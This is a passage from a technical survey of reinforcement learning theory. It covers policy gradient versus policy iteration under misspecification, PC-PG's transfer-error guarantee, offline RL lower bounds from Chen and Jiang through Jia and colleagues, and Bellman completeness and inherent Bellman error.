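On-policy weights also stop helping if the policy then changes abruptly. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) compares approximate policy iteration with policy gradient on the same grouped states. Let ε be the largest difference between the action values of two states in one group, under any policy that treats grouped states alike. Any stationary point of policy gradient loses at most 2ε per step, provided the initial distribution gives every group positive probability. Approximate policy iteration with equal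 weights can lose γε/(4(1 − γ)) or more per step. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, those figures are 2 and about 25. The gap comes from how the two methods search, since they search over essentially the same policies.

His bad example is a line of positions, each with two copies that the class cannot distinguish. Moving left carries no penalty, while staying carries one that is ε smaller in one copy than in the other. Averaging the copies makes staying look ε/2 better than it is in the copy with the larger penalty, which is just enough to change which action is chosen. In a simulation, policy iteration found an optimal policy in its second round, then got worse and ended up cycling between two poor policies.

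Russo then built a second example, where policy iteration cycles just as badly even with on-policy weights. Staying switches the learner from one copy of a position to the other. While the current policy moves on, it rarely visits the copy where staying carries a large penalty, so that copy has almost no weight in the fit and the estimated penalty for staying is too low. The new policy therefore stays, and the weights no longer match the states it visits. (On-policy weights failed in a similar way with Young and Sutton's two routes.) Changing the policy a little at a time fixes this. Russo proves that policy iteration with on-policy weights and partial steps towards the new policy produces the same sequence of policies as one version of policy gradient.

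This explains much of the advantage of an on-policy critic, the fitted value function that a policy-gradient method uses to decide which actions to favor. With grouped states, a least-squares fit weighted by the current policy's visits gives the exact gradient for every change the policy class allows, even where its values are wrong. But Russo's ε is a maximum over all states. For u and v it equals 1, which gives a bound of 2, and that is useless when all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

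### Measuring the error only where a good policy goes

The PC-PG algorithm comes with a guarantee that ignores errors in places the good policy avoids. It always starts from the same state and has to find its own way to the rest, so it keeps every policy it has trained and calls the collection a policy cover. Each round has three parts:

1. It runs the policies in the cover and records which feature directions they visit often. State-action pairs in rarely visited directions get a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), as much as the environment could pay from there on.
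2. It draws state-action pairs from the cover, runs the current policy from each of them, and fits a linear critic to the Monte Carlo returns.
3. It multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of the critic's value, which shifts the policy gradually. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then adds the resulting policy to the cover.

The guarantee depends on the transfer error. Choose any comparator policy π* to compete with. At each update, take the linear function that best fits the current policy's values over the cover, after subtracting the known bonus. The transfer error ε_bias is a bound on that function's mean squared error over the states that π* visits, with actions drawn uniformly at random. With rewards between 0 and 1 and A actions, *PC-PG* proves that with high probability the final policy satisfies

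V(start) ≥ V^π*(start) − ε − √(2A·ε_bias)/(1 − γ).

With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a root mean square error of 0.01 on the comparator's states, the last term is 0.2. The number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the effective number of features, but the explicit bound contains the factor 1/(ε¹¹(1 − γ)¹⁵), which is 10²⁶ for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

In the tree example, the transfer error is zero. If we take any best fit over the cover and reset the three weights for L, R and the state after L so that their values are exact, no prediction inside the tree changes and the fit cannot get worse, so the result is still a best fit. The policy that takes L visits only the start state and the state after L, and the critic is now exact for every action in both. Its value for R is exact because the target is the current policy's actual return in the tree. PC-PG therefore finds a policy worth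 at least 1/2 − ε. It may miss a better policy in the tree, since the theorem only guarantees that it matches policies that stay where the class is accurate.

Earlier guarantees for gradual policy improvement typically require an initial distribution that covers the comparator's states, and they multiply the error by the largest ratio of the comparator's state density to the initial density. If we replace L with a second tree in which only the leftmost path has exact features, that ratio is exponential in H for a learner that starts by acting at random, even though the transfer error on that path is still zero.

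A small transfer error is sufficient but not necessary. In the version with actions A and B, the comparator that takes B visits v, and a cover that reaches both u and v gives them a shared value well below 1. The transfer error is then large and the theorem gives only a weak guarantee, even though a Monte Carlo critic ranks B first. The condition also depends on the fits made during a run, so nobody can check it beforehand from the class alone.

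### Average error against worst-case error

For grouped state-action pairs the guarantee takes a more concrete form. Let the error of a group be the largest difference in reward, or in summed transition probabilities, between any two pairs in it. *PC-PG* proves a loss of at most ε plus

2 · E[largest group error among the actions at s] / (1 − γ)³,

where s follows the comparator's visits. The paper gives the usual result for methods such as Q-learning with exploration bonuses as a loss of about the largest error of any group, divided by (1 − γ)². The comparison depends on how the errors are spread. At γ = 0.9, where no value exceeds 10:

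| Errors of the groups | PC-PG's bound on the loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in groups the comparator meets on 0.01% of its steps, zero elsewhere | 0.1 | 50 |
| 0.001 in every group | 2 | 0.1 |

PC-PG's bound is better only if the comparator's average error is less than (1 − γ)/2, here 5%, of the largest error. The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the exploration bonus, and the paper mentions a different construction that would remove this factor. In the first u and v example, the comparator that takes L reaches no group with an error, so its average error is zero, while the largest error is 1.

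Learning can also require many samples when the error is small everywhere. Du and colleagues recall lower bounds for linear bandits in which every reward lies within ε of a linear function of d features, yet finding an action within order ε of the best takes a number of samples exponential in d. This is consistent with the PC-PG theorem, because a function that fits the cover well can be much further than ε from the truth on the comparator's states, and the transfer error measures this larger error.

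The paper's experiments test exploration, so they provide little evidence about misspecification. In one, the learner must get through one of two long chains where nine out of ten actions at each step are fatal. PC-PG with neural networks succeeded in all 20 runs at every length up to 15, while an ordinary policy-gradient method failed in every run from length 5 on. No experiment compares PC-PG with Q-learning on the tree.

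The guarantee does not carry over to a fixed dataset. PC-PG runs the current policy again for every critic fit, and its bonuses lead it to states it has not yet visited. In the u and v examples, logged returns are a good substitute for these new runs because the learner has no choices left after the first action. If it had a choice at v, the log would contain the logging policy's returns from there, which may be far from those of a better policy. The filtered regression of Amortila and colleagues works with fixed data, but it requires the class to be nearly right at every state-action pair, which rules out both the tree and the shared value.

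### Can value-based methods have a similar guarantee?

*PC-PG* conjectures that the shortage of average-case guarantees is more than a gap in the analysis, and that strong results under misspecification require gradual algorithms like its own. Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, reply that value-based and model-based methods can also tolerate large errors in some states if the errors are small on average, a condition they call locally bounded misspecification. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proved that LSVI-UCB, a linear value-based algorithm, keeps a similar guarantee if a linear model of the transitions is accurate on average under every policy.

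Li and Yang modify algorithms that explore by optimism. After each episode, these algorithms keep all functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, choose the function in this confidence set that predicts the most reward, and follow its greedy policy. The usual set is just wide enough to allow for noise. If the class is misspecified, this set may exclude even the best available approximation, because the approximation's errors look like evidence against it. Li and Yang widen the set by a term that grows with the misspecification level ζ and the number of episodes so far. The optimistic value is then no longer guaranteed to exceed the true value in every state, but their proof needs it to do so only on average over the states that an optimal policy visits.

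For episodes of H steps, the value-based theorem assumes that for every possible function V of the next state, with values between 0 and H, the class contains an f such that

E[|f(s,a) − r(s,a) − E[V(s′)]|^β] ≤ ζ^β for β = 1, 2, 3 and 4,

where the outer average is over the steps of a policy, and the inequality has to hold for every policy. The total loss over K episodes is then at most of order

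√(dH³) · Kζ + √(d²H³K),

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of state-action pairs in which the values at earlier pairs never pin down the value at the next. The model-based version has a similar bound. The second term, spread over K episodes, fades as K grows, so reaching an accuracy of ε above the misspecification error takes about 1/ε² episodes. Li and Yang put the best earlier policy-based method at 1/ε³.

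Users rarely know ζ, so an added procedure tries a sequence of guesses. The guess starts at 1 and halves each phase, and a phase with guess z lasts 1/z² episodes. While the guess is above the true ζ, successive phases produce policies of similar value. When the estimated value jumps by more than a constant times the guess, the procedure stops and keeps the last stable policy. The total loss is of the same order as when ζ is known.

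Requiring the average error to be small under every policy is much stricter than requiring a small transfer error for one good policy. In the tree, some policy takes R and spends nearly all its steps where the class is wrong, so ζ is large and the bound allows a constant loss in every episode. The theorem covers cases where the states on which the class is wrong are hard for any policy to reach, so it doesn't cover the tree, the example that motivated the question.

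Because of the fourth power, even this condition is hard to meet. If some policy spends a share p of its steps in states where the class is off by 1, then ζ is at least p^(1/4), which is 0.1 for p = 0.0001. With d = 10 and H = 10, the bound on the loss per episode is about 100ζ, while no episode can lose more than 10. So the bound is informative only if every policy spends fewer than one step in 10,000 in such states. The condition is still weaker than the older one, which requires an error of at most ζ at every state-action pair, including those no policy reaches.

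These results also concern learners that collect their own data, as PC-PG does. When such a learner overestimates R, it takes R and sees u nine times out of ten, which corrects the shared value, so the 3,500 extra episodes from v could not distort its estimate for long. In a fixed dataset, an error that is small on average under every policy may still be large under the dataset's mixture of states, which need not match how often any policy visits them.

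*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Its theorem requires the class to approximate only the backups that the algorithm makes during learning, whereas Li and Yang require this for every function of the next state. But the approximation must be good at every state-action pair, so the theorem again does not cover a tree with bad features. PC-PG can match a good policy when the class is accurate only where that policy goes. Whether a value-based method can do the same remains open.

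## Is it enough for offline learning that the class contains the right value function?

Most of the failures so far are specific to particular methods. On the w and 2w chain, for instance, a table avoids TD's large error. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) pointed out that nobody had ruled out a better algorithm that escapes every counterexample. They conjectured that no such algorithm exists, even when the class contains Q* and the data has good coverage. Between 2020 and 2024, a series of papers proved the conjecture and several variants of it.

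### What it takes to defeat every algorithm

No single problem is hard for every algorithm, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns that problem's answer will solve it. A lower bound therefore means that for each algorithm, there is some problem on which it fails. The usual proof again uses problems with different right answers whose data look alike, though here an algorithm could tell them apart with a large enough dataset.

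Chen and Jiang call learning efficient if the number of samples is polynomial in the effective horizon, the concentrability coefficient C for all policies, the logarithm of the number of functions in F, and the inverses of the allowed error and failure probability. The polynomial must not include the number of states. They conjecture that for some family of MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor, no algorithm learns efficiently when F consists of exactly the Q* functions of the family's members. The algorithm may access a state only through its value profile, the list of values that the functions in F give it.

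Chen and Jiang could not prove this, but they showed why two natural attempts fail:

- A family with exponentially many MDPs is too small. A learner that knows the list of K candidates needs a number of samples proportional to C·log K, and log K is only about 693 for 2^1000 candidates.
- A small table of states with hidden identities is too easy. If two states have the same value profile, realizability means that they have the same optimal values, so the learner can merge them and solve the merged problem, provided the data contain every state-action pair often enough.

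A hard example therefore needs so many states that the data rarely show the same one twice.

They did prove that coverage is necessary. Their example is a tree with two or more actions at each node, where every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one whose probability is slightly higher. With two actions and 20 levels there are 1,048,576 leaves, and a learner has to find the best one by trial. This is hard even if the learner chooses its own data and has classes that satisfy both realizability and completeness. For each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so every dataset has a concentrability coefficient C of about a million or more. An example that tests whether realizability is enough has to keep C small.

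### Four features and ten steps

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) replaces concentrability with the weaker condition of feature coverage. With a realizable class, feature coverage is enough for ordinary regression, but the paper's example shows that it is not enough for sequential decision-making.

This example has d = 4 features and H = 10 steps, without discounting. Each step has two ordinary states and a hub. From an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next step's hub, and the second leads to the same ordinary state one step later. Both actions at a hub lead to the next hub. Each of the four ordinary state-action pairs has its own feature coordinate, and the hub's feature is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0). The hub's estimated value is therefore (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the estimates for the first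 action in the two ordinary states.

Before the last step, ordinary states give no reward, so θ₁ and θ₂ should both equal the value of the next hub. Under the function class, each hub's value must then be √2 times the next hub's, and the rewards at the hubs make this exactly true. At the last step, every ordinary state-action pair gives a reward of +1 or −1 with mean r₀, and the hub gives √2·r₀. The first hub, where the episode starts, therefore has value r₀ · (√2)^10 = 32r₀ under every policy.

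The dataset contains the four ordinary pairs equally often at each step, but no transition out of a hub. Its feature coverage is the best possible, with an average squared feature of 1/4 in every direction. The starting hub is worth 0 in the version of the problem with r₀ = 0 and 1 in the version with r₀ = 1/32. Both versions have the same recorded transitions, and all their recorded rewards before the last step are zero. The data differ only in the reward at the last step, which is +1 with probability 50% in the first version and 51.6% in the second.

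Telling these coins apart takes on the order of 1/r₀² = 2^10 = 1,024 flips. With exactly 1,024 flips, the two means are only one standard error apart, and identifying the coin correctly 90% of the time takes about 6,700. Doubling the number of steps to 20, or the number of features to 8, raises the 1,024 flips to about a million.

Fitting backwards from the last step shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose the estimates for the ordinary pairs at step 10 are all 0.01 too high. The error then grows by √2 per step:

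| Step | Error at ordinary states, first action | Error at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.320 |

In general, with d features, the construction has d/2 ordinary states per step, and the error grows by a factor of √(d/2) at each step. With eight features, the error doubles each step. The number of samples needed grows with the square of the total error factor, which is (d/2)^H over H steps.

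The theorem assumes that:

- the Q-values of every policy are linear in d known features at each step, with features of length at most 1;
- at every step, the smallest eigenvalue of the data's feature covariance matrix is 1/d, the largest value possible;
- rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the data consist of independently drawn transitions for each step.

For any algorithm, there is then an MDP with deterministic transitions on which it needs on the order of at least (d/2)^H samples to estimate the value of any given policy to within a constant error with probability 0.9. Choosing a policy is just as hard, because if the learner can first either take a sure reward of 0.5 or enter this MDP, it has to determine whether the MDP's value is 0 or 1.

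The example has only 30 states, so the number of states is not the obstacle. A single transition from the first hub would distinguish the two versions, because its reward is 0 in one and 0.29 in the other. Concentrability would require the data to cover such transitions, since every policy visits the hubs.

Completeness would also help, but this class is not complete. If the estimate for the next hub is v, the backup at the ordinary states is v, so a linear function that matches it there must assign √2·v to the current hub. The true backup at the hub is v plus the hub's reward, which equals √2·v only when v is already correct.

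Wang and colleagues give a third condition that avoids the failure, which is a small shift between the data and the policy. At each step h, let C_h be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the average squared next feature under the policy to the average squared feature in the data. Their bound on the squared error of the fitted values contains the product of all the C_h. Even if each C_h is only 1.1, the product over 50 steps is about 117, so the data have to be very close to the policy's own. In the example, every C_h is at least 2.

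### Unlimited data from the wrong state

With a fixed number of steps, more data eventually solves the problem. Each step has its own weights, so the data determine the last step's weights, then those of the step before, working back to the first step. Discounted problems usually reuse one set of weights at every step, which changes the result.

Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, need only two states and one feature. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with a reward of r each time. The features are γ for A and 1 for B, so w = r/(1 − γ) gives both true values for any r. The dataset contains only transitions from A. For these, the Bellman equation reads

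γw = 0 + γw,

which every w satisfies. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 0 if r = 0 and 9 if r = 1, and no number of transitions from A favors either answer. Yet the squared feature in the data is 0.81, when the maximum is 1.

One transition from B would be enough to determine w, because its equation is w = r + 0.9w. So the learner lacks data from a particular state, as in the three-step chain without transitions out of C. A second version of the example gives A another action, which leads to a state C with an unknown reward and its own feature. The class still contains Q*, but the learner has no basis for choosing between the two actions.

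The paper leaves open whether this is the same phenomenon as the growth of errors over a fixed horizon. The two results call for different remedies, however. An exponentially large sample of the same kind overcomes the first lower bound but does not help with the second.

### The best dataset chosen in advance

Both examples depend on a poor choice of data. They have few states, so a dataset spread evenly over all state-action pairs would be enough to solve either one. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether a good dataset always exists.

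In this setting, an oracle knows every MDP in the family but not which one is real. Before seeing any results, it chooses either a list of state-action pairs or a set of policies to run. The learner then receives the exact reward and transition probabilities at every chosen pair, as if it had infinitely many samples there. This removes sampling noise, so there are no small sampling errors that could grow.

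The remaining difficulty comes from bootstrapping. In ordinary regression, an observation at (s,a) gives information about the weights in the direction φ(s,a). A Bellman equation gives information in the direction φ(s,a) − γφ(s′,a′), and the second term can cancel much of the first. In the example with states A and B, it cancels the first term completely, since γ − γ·1 = 0. The oracle can choose φ(s,a), but it doesn't know in advance which φ(s′,a′) will follow.

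One of Zanette's families works as follows. In the start state, a special action pays 1/2 and ends the episode. Every other action is a vector a of length at most 1 with d nonnegative coordinates. A hidden unit vector w determines what these actions do:

- Action a leads to a second state, where the same vectors are available, with probability a·w/γ (or 1 if that is smaller). Otherwise the episode ends.
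- In the "minus" version, these actions never pay anything. In the "plus" version, they pay a·w − γ whenever this is positive.

In the plus version, repeating the action a = w earns 1 − γ forever, for a total of 1, and Q* for every vector action is a·w. In the minus version, Q* for every vector action is zero. Both Q* functions are linear, with one extra feature for the special action. The two versions produce different data only for actions that point almost exactly along w, which at γ = 0.99 means within about 8 degrees. If the dataset contains no such action, the learner cannot tell whether to take the sure 1/2, and a wrong guess loses at least 1/2.

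Let N be 1 divided by the share of a d-dimensional sphere's surface that two opposite caps of this width cover. N grows exponentially with d. At γ = 0.99 and d = 11 it is about 1.3 billion. Zanette proves three lower bounds on the size of the dataset:

| Task and data | What is linear | Smallest useful dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a given policy, with data from chosen policies | That policy's values | N |
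| Find a good policy, with data from chosen policies | Q*, with d + 1 features | N/2^d, or about 630,000 at γ = 0.99 and d = 11 |
| Either task, with state-action pairs chosen directly | Every policy's values | N |

The amount of policy data in the table is the total length of the chosen trajectories. The learner sees every state-action pair that these trajectories could reach.

An online learner solves the family above by trying d + 1 policies, or 12 in this case. It tries a short action along each of the d axes, works out w from the transition probabilities, and then tries w to see whether it is rewarded. Each trial takes one step. The offline learner could also calculate w, but by then it can no longer collect data, so it can't observe whether w is rewarded. This comparison assumes that both learners get exact feedback, so 12 is not a realistic number of episodes.

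The result applies only to problems without a fixed horizon. With H steps and separate weights for each, exact feedback at d·H well-chosen state-action pairs completely determines the values. The result also leaves Chen and Jiang's conjecture open, because no dataset has bounded concentrability for Zanette's family.

### Data from states no policy can reach

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, settled the conjecture with an example in which the data has good coverage. The harm comes from extra data about states that no policy can visit, a condition they call over-coverage.

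The learner makes one decision, at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W that pays a known reward forever. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states, which is part of a very large set of intermediate states. No policy reaches the other, "unplanted" ones. From a planted state, the episode moves to X, which pays 1 per step forever, or to Y, which pays nothing. From an unplanted state it moves to Z or Y. The two families of problems have these numbers, with values for γ = 0.9:

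| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a planted state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unplanted state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of action 1 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Value of action 2 | 2.03 | 4.05 |

The learner should take action 1 in family 1 and action 2 in family 2, and the wrong choice lowers the value by about 1.01. The reward at Z makes planted and unplanted states equally valuable, so the values do not depend on which states are planted. A class of two functions, one for each family, therefore contains the values of every policy in every problem.

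The data cover the start, all the intermediate states, and W, X and Y, but include no transition out of Z, so they omit the reward at Z, the only one that differs between the families. Concentrability holds with C = 16, because no policy reaches Z. In both families, half of all logged transitions from intermediate states end in Y, 1/8 end in X and 3/8 end in Z. The share for X is 1/2 × 1/4 in family 1 and 1/4 × 1/2 in family 2.

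If the data contained only reachable states, every intermediate state in it would be planted. Either 1/4 or 1/2 of the transitions would lead to X, and a few dozen samples would probably be enough. The complete dataset includes those same transitions, but the learner can't pick them out, so it needs to see the same intermediate state more than once. For instance, two visits to one state both end in X with probability 1/32 in family 1 and 1/16 in family 2, but repeat visits are rare when there are many states.

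The theorem holds for any γ between 1/2 and 1 and any S ≥ 9. For each choice, there is a family of MDPs with at most S states and two actions, a class of two functions that contains every policy's values, and a data distribution with C at most 16. Any algorithm that uses fewer than c·S^(1/3) independently drawn transitions returns a policy whose value is at least c′/(1 − γ) below optimal on some member of the family, where c and c′ are fixed constants.

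The constants are weak, so with a million states the explicit version in the proof excludes only datasets of up to about five transitions. But S can grow without limit while everything else in the theorem stays the same, so no sample size that depends only on C, the horizon, the accuracy and the size of the class can be enough. An online learner can take action 2 repeatedly and average the returns, and the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on S.

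The example is also consistent with what Chen and Jiang found about possible proofs. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose the planted states grows linearly with S, so knowing the list of candidate MDPs no longer makes the problem easy.

Several additional assumptions rule out this example. Foster and colleagues note that concentrability and realizability suffice if transitions are deterministic, because one observed next state then gives the exact backup. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) proves that they also suffice under a stronger form of coverage, which would require data from Z. Completeness fails in the example because backing up one family's values through the other family's transitions gives planted and unplanted states different values. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted set.

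Later work still treats these results as barriers. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) gives a bound for a TD-based refinement that includes an inherent Bellman error, while the corresponding Monte Carlo bound does not assume completeness. Adding completeness is not always enough either. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a lower bound for complete classes when the data cover only an optimal policy.

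### Do reachable states or whole trajectories help?

The example relies on data from unreachable states, which real logs don't contain. Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data drawn from a mixture of distributions that policies actually produce. They stack L layers of planted and unplanted states, with the unplanted states of one layer leading to the planted states of the next. The revealing state Z comes after the last layer, and policies reach it with a probability of order 1/2^L. A dataset can therefore satisfy concentrability while almost never including Z.

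For this kind of data, the number of samples must be at least on the order of the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). The theorem is weaker for small C, since 2^(C/32) is only 4 at C = 64, although it passes a million at C = 640. The theorem still rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in C and the horizon and independent of S.

The data in this theorem come from the early steps of an episode and contain no information about later ones. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore study policy evaluation with more natural data, which record all H steps of episodes run by a single policy. They assume that the class contains the values of the policy being evaluated.

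Their explanation starts from states that F can't distinguish because every function in the class gives them the same values. If the state space is also too large for repeat visits, the learner can do no better in the worst case than to merge these states. Its success then depends on how well the data cover the merged problem. Jia and colleagues call the ratio that measures this coverage the aggregated concentrability coefficient, and it can be far larger than the ordinary one.

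The example has three types of state, and F gives types 1 and 2 the same values, which merges them into one group. The policy being evaluated moves from type 1 to type 2 and then to type 3, where it stays, so it has left the group by the third step. The logged policy usually takes another action, which sends half of the group to type 3 at each step and keeps the proportions of types 1 and 2 the same. The group is therefore almost entirely type 1 in the logs. The evaluated policy's action leads from type 1 to type 2, which is still in the group, so a learner that merges the two types estimates that the policy nearly always stays in the group.

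At H = 40, the evaluated policy has at least a 2.5% chance of still being in the group at the last step of the merged model, but fewer than about one in a trillion logged episodes are in the group at that step. The aggregated coefficient is above 20 billion, while the ordinary one is only of order H³ = 64,000. Jia and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound of 2^Ω(H) samples, which is exponential in the horizon, for a class of two functions and an accuracy of 1/15 or finer.

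That bound assumes the data consist of separate transitions. Whole trajectories also show what happens after two particular actions in a row, which would reveal the answer in the example. Jia and colleagues hide this information by replacing each step with K small ones. At each small step, one action keeps the current state and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution. The logged policy picks between them at random, so with K = 21 it gets through an original step without a fresh draw only about once in a million times. Almost every trajectory therefore loses the link between one original step and the next. The evaluated policy always keeps the state, so its value does not change. The exponential lower bound then holds for whole trajectories too, but with a finer accuracy requirement that shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

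Their paper also gives a matching positive result. On the order of C̄·H⁶·log(|F|/δ)/ε⁴ samples are enough to evaluate the policy to within order ε with probability 1 − δ, where C̄ is the aggregated coefficient for the worst pair of functions in F. Merging can reduce the coefficient as well as increase it. If F gives all the states in a step the same value, the aggregated coefficient is 1, however poorly the data cover individual states.

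Trajectory data does help when the class can represent the values of more policies. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk and Weisz, 2024) assumes that every policy's values are linear in d features and that concentrability holds for all policies. Then poly(d, H, C)/ε² trajectories are enough to find a policy within ε of optimal, whatever the number of states. The proof approximates the problem by a linear MDP that skips over certain states, and it uses trajectories because a single transition usually doesn't show where a skip ends. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) covers policy evaluation under similar assumptions. Of the four combinations of data conditions with all-policy realizability that Che lists, only trajectory data with concentrability permits learning from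 a polynomial amount of data.

This is compatible with the lower bound for trajectory data because Jia and colleagues require only that the class contain the evaluated policy's values. The data do not explain the difference between the two results, since the example with three types of state has bounded concentrability for every policy. Jia and colleagues leave open whether their lower bound extends from evaluating a policy to finding a good one.

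| Result | What it assumes | What it shows to be impossible | What escapes remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang, tree | Realizability and completeness, with any data distribution | Finding a near-optimal policy with polynomially many samples | Problems whose dynamics allow bounded concentrability |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear values for every policy, ideal feature coverage, H steps | Evaluating a policy with fewer than order (d/2)^H samples | Very small distribution shift, completeness, or new rollouts |
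| Amortila and colleagues | Linear values, good feature coverage, discounting | Any useful accuracy, even with infinite data | Data from the states where the rewards occur |
| Zanette | Linear values, exact feedback, the best dataset chosen in advance, discounting | Success with a dataset smaller than exponential in d | Choosing new data after seeing earlier results, or a fixed horizon with exact feedback |
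| Foster and colleagues, first theorem | Every policy's values in a class of two functions, C ≤ 16, separate transitions | A sample size that does not depend on the number of states | Deterministic transitions, completeness, or stronger coverage |
| Foster and colleagues, second theorem | The same class condition, bounded C, data from a mixture of policies' visits | A sample size polynomial in C and the horizon and independent of the number of states | Completeness, or whole trajectories when every policy's values are linear |
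| Jia and colleagues | The evaluated policy's values in a class of two functions, C of order H³, whole trajectories | Accurate evaluation with polynomially many trajectories | Bounded aggregated concentrability, or linear values for every policy |

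## Does it help if the class is closed under Bellman backups?

Several of these lower bounds stop applying if the class is Bellman complete, meaning that the backup of every function in F is also in F. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* traces the assumption to a 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration by Munos and Szepesvári, who needed it to control how errors build up across rounds. Completeness is enough for the fitted methods to succeed if the data cover every policy, but it is enough only for some classes if the data cover just one good policy.

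### What completeness guarantees

Jiang and Xie note that in round k of FQE, the mean of the targets at a given state-action pair is the exact backup of the previous estimate f_{k−1}. If this backup is in F, the regression is well specified, and f_k gets close to the backup with enough data. Because f_{k−1} depends on the data, nobody knows in advance which backups F will need to contain, so completeness requires F to contain the backup of every function in F.

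Let e_k be the regression error in round k, which is f_k minus the exact backup of f_{k−1}, and let P replace a function by its average over the next state and the policy's next action. Since Q^π equals its own backup,

f_k − Q^π = e_k + γP e_{k−1} + γ²P² e_{k−2} + … + γ^k P^k (f₀ − Q^π).

The last term is what remains of the starting guess, about 0.5% after 50 rounds at γ = 0.9. The other terms lead to the standard bound, which Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, states for a close relative of FQE. For n transitions and a finite class of |F| functions, the error in the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ and leaving out constant factors, at most

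√(C · ln(|F|/δ) / n) / (1 − γ) + √C · I / (1 − γ).

The first term is the sampling error, and the second is the approximation error. I is the inherent Bellman error, measured as a root mean square over the data, and is zero for a complete class. The concentrability coefficient C appears in both terms because the regressions are accurate on average over the data, but the policy may often visit states and actions that are rare in the data. The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on.

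| Setting | Sampling term | Approximation term |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, C = 4, 1,000 functions, δ = 0.05, n = 100,000, I = 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Four times the data | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A million functions, with I unchanged | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| C = 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| γ = 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

More data reduce only the first term. The argument for FQI is similar, except that the backup includes a maximum and C has to bound the visits of every policy that FQI might produce during its iterations.

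### Why a larger class can be worse

The third row of the table assumes that I stays the same when the class grows. In ordinary regression the corresponding error can only fall, so adding capacity helps until the sampling error begins to dominate. The inherent Bellman error can rise instead, as it did on the three-step chain. On the two-state chain with zero rewards, it rises and then falls again:

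| Class | Contains the true values | Inherent Bellman error | FQE with equal data and γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the zero function | yes | 0 | returns zero |
| All functions (w, 2w) | yes | infinite | diverges from any nonzero start |
| A separate value for each state | yes | 0 | converges to zero |

Each class contains the one before it. The zero function is its own backup, so the smallest class is complete. Adding the other multiples of (1, 2) brings in functions whose backups the class can't represent.

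A definition in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) helps explain the pattern. For two function classes, F and F′, it measures the largest distance from the backup of a function in F to the nearest function in F′. Enlarging F′ can reduce this distance but not increase it, because there are more functions to choose from. Enlarging F can increase it but not reduce it, because there are more backups to approximate. Fitted methods use the same class as both F and F′, so a new function can help approximate the existing backups but also adds another backup to approximate.

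One can repair a class by adding the missing backups, then the backups of those, until nothing new appears. In the two-state chain, adding the feature (1, 1) completes the class. In a large problem, this may continue until the class has nearly as many features as there are states. Some methods allow a separate, larger class F′ for the backups, but its size adds to the sampling error.

### Incompleteness that only slows learning

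The standard bound can be far too pessimistic. In the two-state chain at γ = 0.5, with equal data from both states and w between −1 and 1, the inherent Bellman error is 0.32, so the bound never falls below 0.63, however much data there is. That is large, given that every function in the class values state 1 between −1 and 1. Yet FQE shrinks w by 40% in each round and converges to the right answer.

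Zanette explains such cases by looking at how the approximation error changes near the solution. The Bellman error of a function f is the distance between f and its backup. The local inherent Bellman error I(r) is the largest approximation error among the backups of functions whose Bellman error is at most r. For a linear class that contains the true values, I(r) = βr, where β is between 0 and 1. As the learner approaches the true values, its Bellman error shrinks, and so does the part of the backup that the class can't represent.

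The theorem concerns a method that searches F for a function with a small Bellman error, which is hard to measure because the targets are noisy. If the next state is worth 0 or 2 with equal probability and γ is close to 1, the correct value is close to 1, but its average squared distance from the targets is also about 1. The method therefore subtracts the smallest squared distance that any function in F achieves on the same targets, which removes exactly the noise if the class is complete.

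For an incomplete class, the subtraction also removes part of the Bellman error. In the two-state chain at γ = 0.95, the squared Bellman error is 0.41w² and the subtraction removes 0.361w², leaving 12%. The remainder is still smallest at w = 0. For linear classes, the remainder equals the squared projected Bellman error, which gradient-TD methods minimize.

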